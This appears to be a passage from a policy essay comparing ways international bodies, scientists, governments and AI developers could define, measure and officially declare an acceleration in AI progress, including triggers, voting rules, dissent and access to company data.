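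Any fixed measure also gives people a reason to game it. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed something close to a trigger, in which developers agree on common limits based partly on pretraining loss and do not pass each one until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan objects that loss leaves out much of what makes models capable and is easy to game, and that limiting it would push companies towards other kinds of training. A company could similarly avoid a declaration by withholding a model from public testing. Using two or three measures would make this harder, but would also give people more to argue about when the measures conflict, as loss and the Epoch index do now.

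Anthropic's own threshold shows that fixing a rule in advance does not always prevent a dispute. METR and the company could read the rule differently because applying it takes judgement about what progress to expect and whether AI is plausibly the cause. The hybrid draft avoids this by counting only observed points, but it leaves out the cause, which matters most to anyone worried about AI that improves itself.

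A panel that adopted the hybrid should therefore still be able to declare acceleration when the trigger has not been met, for instance if developers showed it unreleased models far above the public record. It would have to say that it was departing from its rule and why, and scorers should count such declarations separately. Otherwise the panel could improve its track record by choosing afterward which rule it had been following.

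## Who should approve a finding of AI acceleration

Even the hybrid draft needs someone with the authority to publish it. The institutions covered so far offer five models of approval.

| Who approves | Speed | Independence | Access to evidence | Treatment of dissent | Binding on governments? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Governments by consensus (IPCC) | Years | Scientists draft, but governments can cut | Published research | Deletion, or a note in the minutes | No, but they find the text harder to disown |
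| A group of scientists (IARC, UN panel) | Months | High from governments, less certain from industry | Mostly published research | A majority or "broad consensus" can hide it | No |
| One official with a committee (WHO) | Days | Depends on the official | Research and reports from affected countries | The committee's reasons can appear in public | Partly: they must justify much stricter measures |
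| A chair with final say (*International AI Safety Report*) | Months | High from governments, but rests on one person | Published research and company comments | At the chair's discretion | No |
| The developer | Days | Low | Full | Rarely public | No, though the company has promised to act |

The developer has the best evidence of acceleration but is also the party least able to claim impartiality. The WHO can act within days partly because the International Health Regulations require countries to report serious outbreaks. No comparable treaty covers a jump in AI capabilities, so an official ruling on acceleration would depend on whatever companies and governments chose to share.

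### Giving governments a say

Governments argued about their own role when they set up the UN panel. Oweke, who negotiated on AI for a bloc of 134 developing countries, gives a firsthand account of the dispute in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. The developing countries wanted a limited way to guide the panel's administration and a larger role in nominating experts. Richer countries opposed giving governments any way to influence the panel. The two sides could not agree on detailed rules, so they passed a vague resolution and left the panel to write its own procedures.

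While the talks were under way, Morse, Trager and Lall (2025), in *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, suggested a compromise. They reasoned that countries are more likely to use a report they have had a hand in, but that AI changes too fast for a procedure in which one country can hold up everyone else. Their plan has three levels:

1. Working groups of 15 to 20 specialists, including one on capabilities and risks, report every six months and write extra reports on urgent topics. They publish their drafts as soon as the group approves them.
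2. A committee of 15 to 20 experts, none with current ties to industry or government, combines this work into an annual report.
3. A council of 40 states, elected by the General Assembly, votes on the annual report. Two thirds of the council can amend a sentence, and any single state can add a footnote of dissent.

The council would try to adopt the report by consensus. If that failed, adoption would again require a two-thirds majority, which the General Assembly already uses for its most important questions. Morse and colleagues compare the footnotes to the reservations that states attach to treaties.

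If all 40 states vote, a two-thirds majority is 27, so the United States and China could not delete a sentence on their own. But 27 governments could change "AI progress has accelerated" to "may have accelerated", and the experts could not veto the change. The vote measures how many governments accept a sentence, which has little to do with whether it is true. A second weakness is that 14 states could block the report's adoption. Morse and colleagues treat the experts' text as the default but do not explain what happens if a report gets fewer than 27 votes.

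*The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024), written after a workshop held by the Carnegie Endowment and an Oxford research group, proposes two reports to avoid the problem. It argues that no single body can resolve the conflicts between an assessment's goals. Including more countries builds political support but slows the work. Relying on peer-reviewed research makes a report more rigorous but excludes the latest company data.

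Pouget and colleagues therefore recommend that the UN run a broad assessment modelled on the IPCC, with governments deeply involved and several years for each cycle. A separate body would report at least once a year on only the risks of advanced AI. Independent scientists would control the content of this second report, and governments might only endorse its list of questions. Pouget and colleagues think it could handle forecasts and scenarios, which governments would probably politicise. The UN could formally request it as an input to the broad assessment, but neither report should have to wait for the other.

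They found no ideal host for the scientific report. The network of national AI safety institutes has technical knowledge but few member countries. The OECD has long produced yearly expert reports but could hardly include China as an equal partner. The International Science Council, a global body of scientific organisations, raises fewer geopolitical concerns but has less reliable funding.

With two tracks, the scientific report could find in 2027 that AI was accelerating, and the political one might not follow until the 2030s. In the meantime, a reluctant government could say it was waiting for the official answer. If the two reports then differed, each country could cite the one it preferred. Closer coordination would reduce these risks, but Pouget and colleagues warn that pressure to harmonise the findings could compromise the scientists' independence.

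The UN later created roughly what they had advised against, a scientist-led panel within the UN without a parallel political track. They had feared that such a panel would dilute the material on risk without gaining the support that comes from involving governments. They also conceded that if the world could manage only one process, a UN-led scientific report was probably the most workable.

### Leaving governments out

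In the UN University brief *Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation*, Velasco, Fournier-Tombs and colleagues (2025) defend the UN's choice. They argue that scientists keep their credibility when they assess evidence and leave regulation to others. Velasco heads AI policy at the UN office that coordinates the panel's secretariat, so she has an institutional interest in the design.

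Velasco and colleagues model their proposal on the UN's committee on atomic radiation, founded in 1955. The committee evaluates the sources and effects of radiation but sets no standards. Other bodies, such as the International Atomic Energy Agency, use its findings when they write safety rules. Because the committee cannot regulate anyone, governments and industries have less reason to pressure its members. Their proposal for AI would also keep evaluation separate from regulation, but would add annual reports, short evaluations of particular subjects and expertise from companies, with rules on conflicts of interest.

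The separation works for radiation because an existing agency uses the findings. AI has no such agency, so a finding of acceleration would reach many governments without obliging any of them to respond. Radiation science is also fairly stable, as Pouget and colleagues point out, and the committee avoids discussing the economic benefits of nuclear technology, whereas a finding about AI would affect some of the world's most valuable companies.

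Good science may not be enough when so much money is involved. Velasco and colleagues describe a 2005–2008 assessment of agriculture that involved more than 400 experts and criticised industrial farming. The United States, Canada and Australia, among others, rejected the assessment.

Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, would give the work to AI researchers through NeurIPS, a leading AI conference that more than 16,000 people attended in person in 2024. He distinguishes between producing evidence, summarising it and forming a consensus about what it means. Researchers produce plenty of evidence, and he considers the *International AI Safety Report* the best summary, but when he wrote, before the UN panel existed, he saw no institution forming a consensus. He thinks scientists would trust a process they could easily join, and policymakers would trust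 the conference's reputation.

He proposes starting with cheap trials: a working group that meets all year, a category of papers aimed at consensus, and a public debate with surveys of researchers before and after it. His suggested topics include two questions that a panel on acceleration would need answered: which tests of AI deserve trust, and how to set the thresholds that bring a law into effect.

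Bommasani argues that people who disagree about the future can still agree on how to reduce their uncertainty. This seems right for acceleration, though some will object that AI researchers disagree too much. A researcher who expects an explosion in AI capabilities and one who expects a plateau could accept the same measure and wait for the result.

A more serious problem is that NeurIPS depends heavily on funding from the AI industry, whose employees also attend in large numbers and help lead the conference. Bommasani acknowledges this and thinks the conference could manage it much as it manages conflicts of interest in reviewing papers. But a reviewer with a stake in one paper can leave it to someone else, while a finding that the whole industry is speeding up would affect the employers of a large part of the audience.

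The UN panel keeps governments out of its text, but its independence is still in question. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) object in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* that the panel does not explain what counts as consensus or how it treats minority views. The panel warns that developers run many of the safety tests on their own systems, yet it relies on developers' evidence for its claims about capabilities. It names its donors (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but not the amounts they gave. According to Oweke, four of its 40 members work mainly for large American technology companies. Tucker and colleagues stress that none of what they describe is evidence of capture.

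### Evidence in few hands

Most governments could not check a finding of acceleration. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reports that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China 15%. It adds that most countries depend on systems they cannot inspect or audit. Perhaps a handful of delegations in a plenary of 195 would know enough to dispute the evidence, and they would also have the most to gain or lose from the finding.

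A panel of scientists has the same difficulty. The UN's panel, for example, has no right to company data. Embedded evaluators get closer to the data, but on terms the company sets. Pouget and colleagues suggest a trusted intermediary, possibly a national AI safety institute, that would collect confidential data from companies, combine and anonymise the figures, and pass the result to scientists. Governments could require companies to report, or give legal protection to those that report honestly.

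For acceleration, the intermediary could test each company's best unreleased model and tell the panel only whether any of them beat the best public result by more than an agreed margin. The panel would then learn of an unreleased advance without learning which company made it. Outsiders might still guess the company, since there are so few leading developers. The intermediary would also need some way to confirm that each company had submitted its best model.

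Evidence about the cause would be harder to pass on, because an intermediary could not easily anonymise the interviews and staffing records that METR relied on.

### Keeping up with the technology

An IPCC assessment takes six or seven years, and a comparable biodiversity assessment takes about three. OpenAI's pretraining loss began to fall faster only in February 2026, so even a yearly report could arrive after the situation had changed again. Under Morse and colleagues' plan, the council would meet three times a year, so a report finished just after one meeting might wait four months for the next. The plan's working groups could still publish an urgent draft in the meantime.

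Scientists can move faster without a plenary. Global Issues' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026) dates the break-in at Hugging Face to between May and July. The UN Scientific Panel on AI published its brief on 21 September, within three months of the incident's end, by releasing what it called an "advance unedited version". Oweke notes that such briefs receive less scientific scrutiny than the annual reports.

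That may be acceptable for a brief about one incident, but a false declaration of acceleration could disrupt investment and policy around the world. METR needed 11 weeks to study a single company. A fresh judgement about the whole field will probably take at least as long, unless governments and scientists agree in advance what to look for.

### What a losing side could block

Suppose the United States expected a finding of acceleration to bring limits on its companies. Under the IPCC's procedure, it could reject the sentence until other governments weakened or deleted it, which it could not do under majority rule. When the General Assembly appointed the UN panel's members in February 2026, the United States called the panel a "significant overreach" and asked for a recorded vote. It lost by 117 to 2, with only Paraguay on its side, according to UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial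 Intelligence Panel* (2026). Ukraine had reservations about Russia's nominee, citing close links to Russian state institutions, but the Assembly voted on the list as a whole and Ukraine abstained.

A country that cannot block the text of a finding may still be able to keep scientists from gathering the evidence for it. Tucker and colleagues report that in June 2026 an American export-control directive forced Anthropic to disable two of its models worldwide for 18 days. Whatever the reason for that order, a similar one could stop foreign scientists from testing a model. Governments can also cut a panel's funding or end its mandate.

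A government cannot veto a single official's finding, but it can withhold information and pressure the official in private. If a chair has full discretion over the report, a government can only refuse to endorse it, as the United States did in 2026.

A company has no vote under any of these models. In a consensus plenary, it can block a finding by persuading one government, while under Morse and colleagues' plan it would need to persuade 14. It can withhold data from a panel of scientists or from a chair. Its employees may also sit on the panel. Four employees on a panel of 40 cannot outvote the other members, but even one can delay a panel that insists on unanimity. A company that rates itself can avoid a finding by deciding that it has not reached the threshold.

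### Dividing the decision

Governments could approve the definition of acceleration and the trigger beforehand, leaving scientists alone to judge whether AI progress had met them. In the hybrid draft, governments would already have agreed to use the Epoch index and a trigger of 21 points in twelve months. The scientists would then check the index and publish the result within a week, without asking anyone's permission.

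This gives each group the decision it is better placed to make. Setting the trigger means choosing which mistakes to risk, and elected governments have a better claim to make that choice than experts do. Whether the index has risen by 21 points is a question of fact, which experts are better placed to answer. Governments also do the slow negotiating before anyone needs the answer, when none of them knows exactly when the finding will come or how much it will hurt.

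The WHO's emergency declarations already work somewhat like this. Governments wrote the legal definition and an official applies it, but the definition is vague. The Global Observatory's *Four Ways the International Scientific Panel on AI Should Approach AI Risk* describes a closer precedent, the Integrated Food Security Phase Classification. The UN uses it to rate food insecurity in vulnerable countries on a five-level scale, and crossing a set level can trigger intervention. Eleonore Fournier-Tombs, who wrote the article, also worked on the UN University brief.

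Scientists would still take part in the first stage, because governments might otherwise choose a threshold that nobody can measure. Morse and colleagues would have their working group on capabilities propose thresholds. Researchers could debate these at a conference such as NeurIPS, and governments would then choose among those the researchers considered workable.

Governments would also have to agree beforehand what happens when the trigger is met, or each could still leave the costly precautions to others.

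### Where the division could fail

The first danger is a trigger so high that nothing ever meets it. Suppose each of 40 governments would accept any trigger at or above some minimum. Under consensus, the most reluctant government sets the trigger, and if it insists on 60 points in a year, the trigger is 60, more than four times the present pace. Under a two-thirds rule, the trigger has to satisfy only 27 governments, so the 13 most reluctant cannot push it up. Morse and colleagues' voting rule is therefore easier to defend for the trigger than for the findings, because a trigger is a choice and cannot be true or false.

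Definitions also become outdated, and only governments could change this one. The WHO's new pandemic class took legal effect fifteen months after it was agreed. At its current pace, the Epoch index would rise by roughly 18 points in that time. Governments could let the scientists replace an outdated test with an equivalent one, and keep only the right to reject the replacement within, say, sixty days.

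Governments might also want the trigger to include the cause, which the hybrid draft leaves to a separate statement. If they added "because of AI" to the definition, the scientists would need the evidence that companies redact, and a company could prevent a declaration by withholding that evidence.

Attaching automatic consequences to a finding would create a different weakness. If a finding immediately imposed limits on AI companies, the scientists would in effect be regulators, and governments and companies would have more reason to influence which scientists were chosen. Some scientists might also hesitate to report a result because they feared its effects, as some members of the WHO's mpox committee seem to have done. A milder consequence, such as requiring governments to meet within thirty days and publish their response, would put less pressure on the scientists, but governments could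 still meet and do nothing.

Finally, the arrangement needs the countries where the leading developers are based to take part. Other governments could adopt a definition without the United States and apply it to public models, but they could not compel American companies to submit unreleased ones. The scientists might then announce an acceleration months after it had begun inside a company.

### Drafts, dissent and conflicts of interest

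Publishing the scientists' draft before governments approve it would make the governments' changes visible. Stavins publicised the cuts made in Berlin through a letter of complaint, but under Morse and colleagues' plan anyone could compare the two versions. A government might hesitate to replace "has accelerated" with "may have accelerated" if it had to explain the change in public.

If the scientists publish their draft before governments approve the text, journalists may report it as the finding, as happened when the aspartame classification leaked. For a long report, the benefit of publishing early probably outweighs this risk. A one-sentence declaration could move markets, so the scientists might do better to release their original wording on the same day as the approved text. In the divided arrangement, governments don't edit the finding, so the draft worth publishing is the scientists'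 proposal for the definition and trigger.

Dissent footnotes would let a minority object without stopping the majority. Morse and colleagues would also allow footnotes from unanimous councils of industry and civil society representatives. The Irish representative to the first *International AI Safety Report* used a similar right in the interim edition to call its tone "excessively negative". Footnotes from dozens of governments could obscure a short finding, so a panel might limit each dissenter to a few sentences about the evidence and print them next to the finding.

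Scientists disagree too, particularly about probabilities. The hybrid draft calls for an early notice when the panel sees at least a 20% chance of accelerated progress. If the members' median estimate were 22%, the panel would issue a notice even though many members might put the chance below 20%. Publishing every member's estimate, without names if necessary, would show how close the decision was.

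On the day the panel was appointed, the United Kingdom urged its members to agree on a procedure for managing differences of opinion and to make it public. Five months later, Tucker and colleagues were still asking for one. They also want summaries of the panel's meetings, calibrated language for uncertainty, and a standing committee that can exclude members with conflicts of interest from particular decisions. Members who work for AI companies could then explain technical evidence to the others but would not take part in judging whether the trigger had been met.

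A panel could also publish a list of the data it requested, whom it asked, and what each company or government refused to provide. METR did something similar when it listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The panel's list would let readers tell whether it had looked for an acceleration and found none or had not been allowed to look.
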